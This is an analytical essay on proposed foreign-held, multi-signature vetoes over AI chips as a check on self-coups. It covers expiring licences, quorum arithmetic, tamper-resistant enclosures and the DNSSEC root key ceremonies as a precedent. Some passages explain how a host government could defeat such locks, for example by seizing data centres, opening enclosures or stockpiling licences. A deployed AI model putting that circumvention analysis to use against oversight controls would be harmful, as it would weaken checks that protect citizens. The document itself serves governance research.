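# Foreign-Held Vetoes over Domestic AI Compute and the Sovereignty of the Host State

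## What is a foreign-held veto over AI compute, and what is it meant to prevent?

A foreign-held veto over AI compute is an arrangement that lets people or organizations in one country shut down AI chips located in another. The chips run only with a cryptographic signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the keyholders live abroad and decline to sign, the chips stop, and the host government cannot produce the signatures itself. Researchers have proposed versions of this since 2024, at first to restrain reckless AI development and later to restrain a government that might use AI to seize or entrench power. No multinational veto of this kind appears to operate anywhere, so most of the evidence on how one would fare comes from other cases in which one country could shut off something another relied on.

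### Why chips are the thing to control

Compute means processing power, in practice large clusters of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it with data and algorithms as one of the three technical inputs to AI. Training is the phase in which a model learns from data. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that training a leading system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and that training compute grew by a factor of 350 million over the previous 13 years. Running a finished model for many users, or running many copies of it at once as workers, also takes large numbers of chips.

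Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues draw four consequences from this. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and consume a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep them from a particular buyer. Computing capacity is measurable. Finally, very few firms make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this concentration with the nuclear trade, where each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that three companies dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips as of 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

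A foreign veto depends heavily on this concentration. Someone has to build the lock into the chips before they reach the host country, and a country that made its own chips could leave the lock out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that countries could eventually set up domestic production, which would remove the opportunity for control through the supply chain. Control over chips also does little to restrict small, specialised models. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than humans can and needed about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. A government that wanted AI to do the work of a large part of its staff would probably need far more hardware than that, and a veto could block this kind of large-scale use.

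### Hosts, keyholders and quorums

The host state is the country where the chips are located. The host government is only the people who hold executive power there, and excludes the citizens, the parliament and the courts. A parliament might ratify a foreign veto, and most citizens might want it, while the government of the day wants to end it.

A keyholder is any person, company, state or body whose signature the chips require before they can run or their rules can change. When there are several keyholders, the quorum is the number who must sign. Under a *k*-of-*n* quorum, any *k* of the *n* keyholders can give approval, so *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. For example, with nine keyholders and a quorum of six, four refusals stop the chips from running.

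The choice of *k*, the number of parties that must sign, determines who can stop the chips. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that start work only when all parties have signed, so any single party can stop them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the opposite arrangement for operating licences, the signed permissions that let chips run for a fixed time. A licence from any one of a set of major states would be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused. This protects users against a single hostile state, but it doesn't protect against a host government that belongs to the set, because that government can sign for its own chips.

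If the host government controls *h* of the keys, through its own officials or through people it can coerce, keyholders abroad can block it only when *h* is smaller than the quorum, *k*. Adding foreign keyholders to a scheme therefore does not create a foreign veto if the host can still reach the quorum without them.

### The threat

In a self-coup, leaders already in office seize more power by removing the limits on it. They start with legal authority, the security services and the treasury, which a rebel army officer lacks. But they have also needed many other people to cooperate. When right-wing officers and politicians took over Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, civil servants refused to obey them, a general strike shut the city down, and the putsch collapsed within days. In August 1991, members of the Soviet government tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the special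 forces they counted on declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

AI could remove this check. At present, the people who watch opponents, process arrests, move money, run the power grid and operate weapons can resign, leak, stall or disobey. If AI systems could do enough of these jobs and followed the leader's orders, refusal by soldiers, officials and engineers would weaken the leader much less. This argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will become far more general than chatbots, and that the leader will have physical force that doesn't depend on willing soldiers, which software alone cannot supply. It also assumes that the systems will obey, although their developers might have trained them to refuse such orders.

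People who take the forecast seriously are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI in its research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The note lists an AI-enabled dictatorship among the dangers of a project run by the United States alone.

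Unlike a loyal army, an AI workforce stops working when its chips stop. Anyone who can withhold the permission those chips need to run can therefore withdraw the workforce's labour, much as the Berlin civil servants withdrew theirs. A veto over compute is an attempt to restore the old power to refuse at the one point where a heavily automated government would still need someone else's consent.

### Why the keys would lie abroad

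The obvious keyholders are domestic. Sastry and colleagues suggest that, within one country, control could go to government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. A regulator or an auditor may be an adequate check on a careless company, but both are vulnerable to the host government. A leader in the middle of a self-coup can replace the regulator with someone who gives approval the next morning, arrest the auditor, or obtain a court order from a judge who owes their job to the leader.

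The host state's police and courts cannot reach a keyholder in another country. The host government can still threaten trade or press the keyholder's own government to intervene, but these are slower and more public than an arrest. Forethought adds that few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so the median leader in a coalition of democracies is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random, and that each member country has its own reason to fear domination by another. This is a fair argument that several governments would seldom all be complicit, but it does not establish that any of them would act against a friendly government, which requires much more than not being complicit.

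Even if the keys are safe abroad, the chips are in the host country, where the government can send soldiers and engineers to them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design for chips that halt without fresh authorisation. The design is mainly meant to stop a well-funded private group working in secret, for instance on a billion-dollar project. Its "ambitious" case is a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them. A government breaking a foreign veto would be this second kind of adversary, so a lock that would defeat smugglers might still fail against it.

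### Where the idea came from

The proposal that later work cites most often is a short passage in a paper by Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They suggested that several parties share control of a metaphorical "start switch" for large AI jobs through digital "votes" and "vetoes". The aim was to prevent risky training runs, and the parties could equally be regulators, auditors or foreign states. They cited as a precedent permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to release them. The comparison supports the idea that use of a dangerous machine can be made to require several people's approval, but it gives less support to a veto across borders, because those who hold the codes to a country's weapons normally answer to the same government. Weapons stationed in one country with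 their codes held in another are a closer case.

The paper also argued against its own suggestion. It said that shared control could diffuse power by stopping lone actors, but could also give every veto holder enormous power, and that vetoes meant to protect people have often blocked desirable projects. Keyholders would need to know what they were approving, which might expose commercial or personal secrets. The paper called the mechanism speculative and said that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

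Later proposals gave the keys to states. Belfield listed multiparty approval of large training runs as a feature that an international agreement on advanced chips might use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) described chips with an added security processor that states could configure to require several governments' approval for a large new training run. Aarne and Petrie extended this to the rules on the chips themselves, which would change only if all participating states, or a large fraction of them, signed the change. They were mostly concerned with rivalry between states, and how to assure each that none would race ahead.

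Forethought's note comes closest to describing a veto aimed at a host government. It describes a joint AGI project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, and half of the computing capacity would be on its territory. But the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the models' weights, the numbers a model needs to run, and divide them among the members so that two-thirds would have to agree to decrypt them. Four of the nine members could therefore block decryption. Forethought says these measures are meant to guard against American defection, for example by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. It says the wider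 design is meant to give other countries a meaningful say over a small number of decisions while leaving daily ones to the United States. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and does not plan to pursue it.

*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of kill switch recently proposed in American politics, for the emergency shutdown of AI systems that are causing harm. Some of the proposals would let government officials order the shutdown. Such a switch may be useful against a runaway system or a criminal, but in a self-coup a leader could use it against the computers of opponents, courts or newspapers. Aarne and Petrie raise a similar worry about operating licences that only the local government can issue.

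### Three things that people call a foreign switch

In public debate about "kill switches", people conflate three powers that differ in what they stop, how fast they stop it, and whether anyone has them yet.

The veto itself would consist of withholding a signature that chips need to keep running. It would work on machines that the host country owns and houses, and would stop them by the time their current licence expired. No group of countries can yet exercise such a veto jointly. Ansari graded 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative and put multiparty control on the lowest step, with no prototype yet built. Off-switches inside the chip were graded one step higher, as plausible engineering that still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this sort would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take a further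 four years before enough chips carried them. A quicker route would be to add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as possible but very unlikely to hold against a state, unless it is backed up by cameras or other means of detecting tampering.

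Withdrawing a remote service is already routine. A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, can close a customer's account in minutes, as can a company that runs a model on its own machines for customers elsewhere. Ansari rates this kind of cut-off as deployable now. It has no effect on chips that the customer owns and runs, and a customer who loses one provider can look for another. A state whose own companies supply the services has little to fear from a foreign cut-off, so this method gives outsiders the least hold over the United States, the host that Forethought had in mind.

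States can also refuse to supply parts, updates or new chips, through export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and required licences for five more countries. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, described the same rule as a way to stop Chinese users from renting abroad the chips they may not buy. An export licence permits only the shipment, so chips that have arrived keep working whether or not the seller's government approves. Refusing supplies therefore weakens a host slowly, as its machines fail or become outdated. Unlike the withdrawal of services, it can also be used against the United States. Forethought lists a refusal by allied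 countries to supply chips or chipmaking machines among the threats that might bring the US government into a joint project.

Foreigners' existing powers thus either work quickly but can be escaped by a host that owns its machines, or are hard to escape but slow. The proposed veto would work quickly even on machines the host owns, which attracts people worried about a self-coup but may also lead governments to refuse it. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since many states will not accept foreigners having that much leverage.

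### Two predictions

On one view, the veto restrains the host government. A leader who knows the chips will be shut off has less reason to attempt a power grab that depends on them, and one who tries anyway loses the AI workforce when it is needed most. In Aarne and Petrie's technical version of this argument, a state bound by rules it cannot rewrite alone cannot leave the arrangement suddenly. If it can make chips, it may leave gradually by producing ones without the lock, but this gives the other parties time to react. They add that no single state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

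The rival prediction is that the veto provokes what it was meant to prevent. The host government seizes the data centres and the people who run them, puts its engineers to work on breaking the locks, and builds or buys replacements that need no foreign signature. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that further controls on chips will add to adversary countries' incentive to develop an alternative computing ecosystem. That prediction concerns adversaries under American restrictions. A friendly state that had agreed to a veto might feel less urgency, at least until someone used it. Friendly states do react, though, and in July 2026 *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) described a wave of measures in the European Union and Britain to build up their own technology, as the United States showed it could use an AI "kill switch".

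Both predictions could hold for the same country at different times. Soldiers can occupy a data centre in an afternoon, but a chip industry takes many years to build. If the locks still work after the occupation, the host government has the buildings but no working AI until it can replace the chips, and parliament, courts and citizens have that long to act. If the locks fail, or if the government resented the veto and began replacing the chips years earlier, the foreign keyholders can no longer stop it from using AI.

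## How would keys held in several countries control AI chips?

The most developed plan for chips that need signatures from several countries appears in three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA and published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and two colleagues, gives the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and a third report (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the international uses. The plan was designed with rival powers in mind, so some of its choices would suit a veto over a host government, but others would make that veto weak.

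### The lock and the keys

The design puts each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so it can stop the AI chip from working. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system erases the secret keys inside, and it could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which means foreign keyholders could stop the chips but not destroy them.

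Each keyholder has a secret key, or private key, for signing and a public key that lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. Aarne and Petrie call the keyholders "approvers" and expect them to be major states or groups of states. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.

The approvers sign updates to the firmware, which contains the rules the chip must follow. When the operator loads an update, the guarantee processor computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and checks each signature on it against the matching public key. It ignores repeat signatures and signatures from anyone who is not an approver, and accepts the update once it has *k* valid signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, *k* equals *n*, the total number of approvers, so every approver must sign.

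Updates can also change the list of approvers and the number of signatures required. If fewer than all *n* keyholders must sign, a host government that persuaded enough of them to approve one update could use it to remove all the others. A scheme meant to restrain the host would need to require more signatures for changes to the list than for anything else, which the design allows.

The host also has to trust the factory not to build hidden means of control into the device, and the keyholders have to trust it to install their keys and no others. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body or several states monitor production and test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 doctored devices into the supply, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

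### Rules that expire

In Aarne and Petrie's design, a single approver can stop the chips by declining to sign the next update, because each update has a limited lifetime. The device measures this lifetime with its own clock and locks down if the operator has not installed a new update before it ends. Without the limit, the chips could go on running under the old rules. Aarne and Petrie chose the limit mainly to make everyone install the latest rules. They give three months as an example, but the first versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

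Aarne and Petrie see this as a danger because an approver could demand concessions from the others by threatening to let all the chips lock. An approver that had found a way around the lock on its own chips would have an even stronger motive, since it could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. They propose letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current update. New rules would still need every approver's signature, but a deadlock over them would no longer stop the chips from working.

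The threshold for extending the current rules therefore determines whether foreign approvers can veto a host government's use of the chips. If any *m* of the *n* approvers can extend the rules, it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals to stop the chips, however many signatures a new rule needs. In the simplest variant, one signature is enough for an extension. Like licences that any one state can issue, this gives no protection against a host government that is itself an approver, because it can sign the extension alone.

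Raising the threshold solves this but brings back the risk of hostage-taking. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could threaten to shut down the third. Aarne and Petrie also worry about low thresholds, because a few approvers could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. Among other safeguards, they propose keeping each approver's private key in a device that will not sign two conflicting updates, but they leave the details to further research.

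### Should one party be able to stop everything?

Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto so that AI development could continue only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. They think this might be justified because its consequences could be global and even existential. They find this most feasible if the veto applies only to chips used for research and development, while chips that run finished models keep working.

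One objection to this arrangement is that any failed negotiation could shut down an entire industry, and each approver could exploit this. Major states would probably not accept an indefinite block on their advanced AI research. Aarne and Petrie expect large states to resist majority voting too, since the others could combine against them, and to bargain for their own vetoes. But they add that a supermajority's power over a single state could be desirable as a check on concentrated power, and that states might agree to it if they were unsure which of them it would be used against. The reports don't address the problem of a self-coup more directly than this.

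The proposal would keep some chips working through a baseline ruleset, a minimal set of permissions that a device falls back on when its current rules or licence expire. This ruleset, which the proposal compares to a bill of rights, would always permit small computations. It could also permit particular jobs that authorities had signed as safe in advance, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. A lapse would then do less damage, so states might accept the arrangement more readily.

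A leader attempting a self-coup needs to run finished models on a large scale but may not need to train new ones. If the baseline ruleset permits this, foreign keyholders can stop the host's AI laboratories from training models but cannot stop its automated police. A limit on the size of each cluster would constrain training more than use, because many small clusters can run separate copies of the same model. Ideally, the ruleset would allow a hospital's computations and block those of a secret police force, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that the hardware cannot establish who really benefits from a computation.

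The baseline ruleset would also be hard to correct. It is meant to guarantee permissions that nobody can later withdraw, so if it contained a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a repair. The authors expect the ruleset to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

### Licences checked inside the chip

Operating licences separate the permission to run from the rules about what may run. A ruleset would normally be the same for everyone, but the issuer of a licence can refuse it to a particular owner or device. Licences are therefore much better suited to a veto over one country, because keyholders could stop the host's chips alone. If all the participating countries' chips depended on the same expiring update, keyholders who let it lapse would lock their own chips along with the host's, and would probably hesitate to do so.

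In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie moves the check from a separate processor into the AI chip itself. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks sit among the ordinary circuits, and each controls some simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. Every block follows the same procedure:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and blocks its function.
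2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the function stops again when the allowance reaches zero.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. Since the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, a data centre would need new signatures to resume work after a power cut. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of the blocks would occupy only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

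The two designs also differ in whether the keyholders can be changed. Petrie would build the public keys permanently into the circuit, so no group of signers could vote out a foreign keyholder. Replacing a keyholder who lost a key or defected to the host government would therefore require making new chips. Petrie recommends a quorum to guard against the theft of signing keys, but leaves approval by several independent parties to future work.

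A chip need not stop completely when its licence lapses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any licensing system into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that acts when the licence runs out. The meter could count hours, energy or operations, and the throttle could shut the chip down or only slow it. Ansari describes a scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A host state might accept this more easily than a complete stop, but a government that relied on AI for most of its work would still lose nearly all of its AI capacity.

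### Why the chips stop without a message

A chip's owner can block a shutdown command, because the owner controls every cable and antenna that leads to the chip. Petrie and his colleagues therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The chip needs new licences to keep running, so if a host government cuts the connection to the outside world, the chip stops when its current licence runs out.

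The chip cannot distinguish a refused licence from one held up by a broken cable, an earthquake or a war. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications, and backup delivery by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. The licences that Petrie and Aarne describe could arrive by any channel, including a one-way link into a data centre with no internet connection. Embedded off-switches, however, need traffic in both directions, because random numbers have to leave the data centre before licences can come in. This takes only about 10 kilobytes, but operators of isolated data centres may object to letting anything out.

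Expiry is also slow, because the chips keep working until their current licence runs out, even if the keyholders stop signing on the day a self-coup begins. With three-month licences, a leader who acted on a random day would have about six weeks on average, and one who acted just after a renewal would have almost three months. The Kapp Putsch, by comparison, was over within days. To stop a power grab while it is happening, a veto would need licences that last for days at most and keyholders who are available to sign that often.

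### An example with seven keyholders

Suppose a host state's chips need licences signed by five of seven keyholders, and two of the seven live in the host state and sign whatever its government wants. The government still needs signatures from three of the five keyholders abroad. Any three refusals block the licence, because they leave only four signatures. Aarne and Petrie give the number of refusals needed to block as *n* − *k*, where *n* is the number of keyholders and *k* is the number of signatures required, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. In this example *n* − *k* is two, and two refusals would still leave the five signatures needed to renew the licence.

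Keyholders may also fail to sign because they are ill, have lost their equipment or have forgotten the date. Suppose that each of the seven is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. The renewal succeeds if no more than two are missing. The chance is 47.8% (0.9^7) that nobody is missing, 37.2% that exactly one is, and 12.4% that exactly two are. These add up to 97.4%, so about 2.6% of renewals would fail by accident.

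With a renewal every three months, this means one accidental failure in about ten years. Daily renewals would fail about nine times a year, if absences on one day are unrelated to absences on the next. The keyholders could reduce the risk by starting early enough to allow a second attempt. Under the same assumptions, both attempts would fail about once in 1,500 renewals.

The choice of quorum involves a compromise between accidents and protection against the host:

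| Signatures required (of seven) | Refusals that block | Foreign signatures the host needs | Renewals that fail by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 15% |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 52% |

Requiring all seven signatures may be tolerable for occasional rule changes, when the parties can wait for a missing keyholder. It would be unworkable for permission to keep the chips running, at least with keyholders this unreliable. Requiring five looks like a reasonable compromise, but the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that keyholders become unavailable independently of one another. A war, a pandemic or pressure from one powerful government could make several unavailable at once.

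### What exists today

When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, there was still no prototype for control by several signatories. The unsolved problems included how to manage the keys, who would choose the signatories, and what to do if one does not respond.

Some of the components exist. The manufacturer fuses keys into the H100, which checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock extra functions of their chips. In both cases, however, a company holds the keys, and its customers have no reason to expect a political shutdown.

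Tamper-resistant enclosures are also on sale, though for much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four cryptographic products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the main American certification scheme. It is unclear whether these would withstand an attack by a state, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. According to a recruitment notice by jonathan h, a company called TamperSec is working on enclosures for AI hardware. An early prototype of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which could help verify what the chip is doing, but it is still far from being a lock controlled by keys held abroad.

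A state that holds the chips can attack their protections, and Aarne and Petrie accept that some inspections would probably still be needed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the full design would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to spread, roughly in line with the estimate Ansari cites. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, but those parts might be easier to disconnect.

Experts disagree about whether hardware of this kind could work between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". These estimates are for hardware that verifies what a state does with its chips. A lock that has to hold after the state has openly turned against it is probably harder to build. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is adoption rather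 than technical feasibility. Both obstacles seem serious for a foreign veto, since the host would have to accept chips designed to resist its own government.

The nearest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, which the US Congress was considering in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The act is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a March 2026 version that would give the government up to a year to require safeguards on exported chips, and would count periodic audits as a sufficient safeguard. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is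 Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Tracking would help American officials locate chips, but would give no foreign government a say over whether they run.

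## What do the internet's root key ceremonies show about keyholders from many countries?

Since 2010, volunteers from around the world have helped guard the cryptographic key at the top of the internet's domain name system. The key belongs to ICANN, the non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The arrangement resembles a multinational quorum, because the device that stores the key normally stays locked until at least three volunteers come to the United States to open it. But ICANN can use the key without the volunteers if it has to, and in April 2020 it used the key with none of them in the room.

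### What the root key signs

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists where to find the servers for each ending, such as .com or .de. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, originally had no reliable way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, which could send a user to a fake bank site. The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) added signatures that resolvers can check.

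Kolkman (2015) explains in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* that a resolver comes with one public key installed and trusts other keys only through a chain of signatures that begins with that key. The private half of that key is the root key, which signs a set of lesser keys. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, generates these lesser keys, which sign the root zone every day.

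Anyone who secretly copied the root key could forge answers that resolvers in every country would accept as genuine, so people far outside the United States had a stake in who held it. *ICANN's New Global Internet Security System* (Ermert, 2010) reported criticism that ICANN would generate and store the key only on American soil. ICANN responded to this distrust of the host country by inviting outsiders to take part in the key ceremonies, but it kept the key in the United States. Twenty-one experts from 18 countries attended the first ceremony, near Washington, in June 2010.

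### How a ceremony works

ICANN keeps the key at two duplicate sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year it holds a ceremony at one of them:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
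2. Staff, volunteers and outside auditors enter a guarded room, after people elsewhere have granted them access.
3. Staff open the safes. These contain the signing device, which has no network connection, and a set of deposit boxes.
4. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site, called cryptographic officers, unlock their boxes. Inside are smart cards in tamper-evident bags, and the officers check the seals and serial numbers.
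5. Staff use the cards to activate the device and sign Verisign's keys, following a published script.
6. Staff seal everything in new bags and return it to the safes.

A root key ceremony takes three to eight hours and needs at least a dozen people, according to ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN streams the ceremony live and publishes the recordings. The signing device destroys its contents if someone tries to open it, or even drops or shakes it.

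Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, hold shares of a backup for use after a disaster and have no part in unlocking the device. Schneier (2010), in *DNSSEC Root Key Split Among Seven People*, quoted a news report that at least five of them would have to bring their keys to an American base to restart the system. Reports like this encouraged the belief that seven people control the internet. The recovery holders cannot stop routine signing. They could obstruct a recovery by staying at home, but only after ICANN had lost its working copies of the key.

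### Where the volunteers come from

ICANN runs the ceremonies through a function called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the current volunteers, with a country code for each:

| Group | Countries listed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, Culpeper | Australia, Chile, Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, United States, Zimbabwe | 3 of 7 |
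| Officers, El Segundo | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery key share holders | China, Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, United States (two) | 5 of 7 |

The 21 volunteers come from 17 countries, and only three are listed as American. By listed nationality, the host country's volunteers fall well short of a quorum in every group.

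The country codes probably overstate the volunteers' independence from the American government. In the minutes of a special board meeting in April 2020, ICANN (2020) counted three of the seven Culpeper officers as based in the United States. IANA's list shows only two Americans among the officers who held those posts at the time, so at least one officer with a foreign code lived within reach of the American police. The three based in the United States would have been just enough for a quorum. A designer of a foreign veto over AI chips would need to consider where keyholders live as well as their citizenship.

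The volunteers nominate themselves, and ICANN excludes its own staff and Verisign's. Many serve for a long time. Four of the current 21 have held their posts since 2010, and a Russian volunteer appointed that year stayed on after the invasion of Ukraine, until 2023. So far, international tension has not reduced the group to citizens of friendly states, perhaps partly because the volunteers have so little power over the system.

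### Opening the boxes without the officers

The smart cards stay in the building, and the officers take home only the metal keys to their deposit boxes. Kolkman, then an officer himself, explained that in an emergency ICANN staff could proceed without the officers by drilling open the boxes, tearing open the bags and using the cards to activate the signing device. He said ICANN keeps the cards and the device in the same place because the signing key has to be available at such times. ICANN's board minutes describe the sites as "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" after a disaster.

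ICANN had previously drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by Kim Davies, who runs IANA (Davies, 2020). The presentation also describes two emergencies that tested the arrangement within three months.

The first emergency began on 11 February 2020, when staff in El Segundo were replacing the lock on a safe. They dialled the right combination, but the bolt did not move. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced that IANA had postponed the next day's ceremony and was considering moving it to Virginia. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe, and triggered some of its defences against burglars. Davies worried that the officers might have to fly home before the work was finished. The ceremony took place four days late.

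The officers were present and ICANN wanted them there, so the drilling did not override anyone. But it suggests that such a safe can delay people who control the building for roughly a day or two, even when they are trying not to damage what is inside. A government that had taken over the site would not face a much harder task.

The pandemic was a better test because it kept the officers away. Davies (2020) reported in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that by the end of March some had withdrawn and others could not get flights. One officer, Moonesamy (2020), wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that the country where he lived had suspended flights abroad. ICANN could not wait, because the existing signatures ran only to the end of June. Without new ones, resolvers that check signatures would have begun rejecting genuine answers in July, and the board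 expected names to stop working across much of the world.

ICANN's board approved a ranked list of options. ICANN would hold the ceremony as planned if it could, or else find a date that suited all three US-based officers. If neither was possible, staff in Los Angeles would hold it alone. As a last resort, ICANN would stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators everywhere to turn off signature checking, which the board thought might permanently destroy trust in DNSSEC.

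ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. It considered drilling open three deposit boxes (The Register, 2020), but the officers cooperated, so this was unnecessary. Four of the seven sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in Los Angeles, who stood in for them on 23 April. Only seven people were in the room, all staff of ICANN or its affiliate, while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. Officers did not attend in person again until 2022, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group.

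A few weeks before the ceremony, an internal ICANN committee had revised the formal rules to permit this. ICANN's procedures did not require public comment, but it consulted the officers and other specialists. Sergey Myasoedov argued on a mailing list for network operators that the volunteers were the public's only source of confidence. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, pointing to the outside audits and published recordings, and hoped that confidence did not depend on the volunteers alone.

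The staff also signed nine months of keys instead of three, in case they could not meet again that year. ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign quarter by quarter. This was sensible for the internet but would be dangerous in a scheme meant to restrain a government. If keyholders abroad signed nine months of operating licences because of a pandemic, a leader who got hold of them could ignore the keyholders until the licences ran out. The embedded off-switches that Petrie describes would make licences harder to stockpile, because each one must match a new random number generated by the chip.

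The officers have apparently never deliberately refused to attend. In theory, five refusals among a site's seven officers would prevent a normal ceremony, but ICANN could respond by holding the next one at the other site, appointing new officers or drilling open the boxes. The officers can therefore block a signing only if ICANN is willing to respect their refusal. AI keyholders who kept their signing keys abroad would be in a stronger position, because the host government could not get a signature by drilling into anything on its own territory.

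### What the volunteers contribute

Davies said that ICANN wants to prevent all unauthorised access but worries most about access that nobody notices, because ICANN can replace the root key if it knows that someone has misused it. The officers are there to make secret misuse difficult. An intruder would have to open a safe, a deposit box and a sealed bag without leaving marks that an officer would find at the next ceremony.

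After the 23rd ceremony, in November 2015, Kolkman publicly testified that he had checked the safe and the bags and found no sign of tampering. He also quoted an estimate that, if 5% of participants were dishonest, conspirators would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of compromising the key. Under that assumption, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, so most of the protection in the estimate has to come from the other participants. Many of those participants are ICANN employees in the United States. An order from the American government could reach all of these employees at once, and the estimate doesn't cover that risk because it is based on individual dishonesty.

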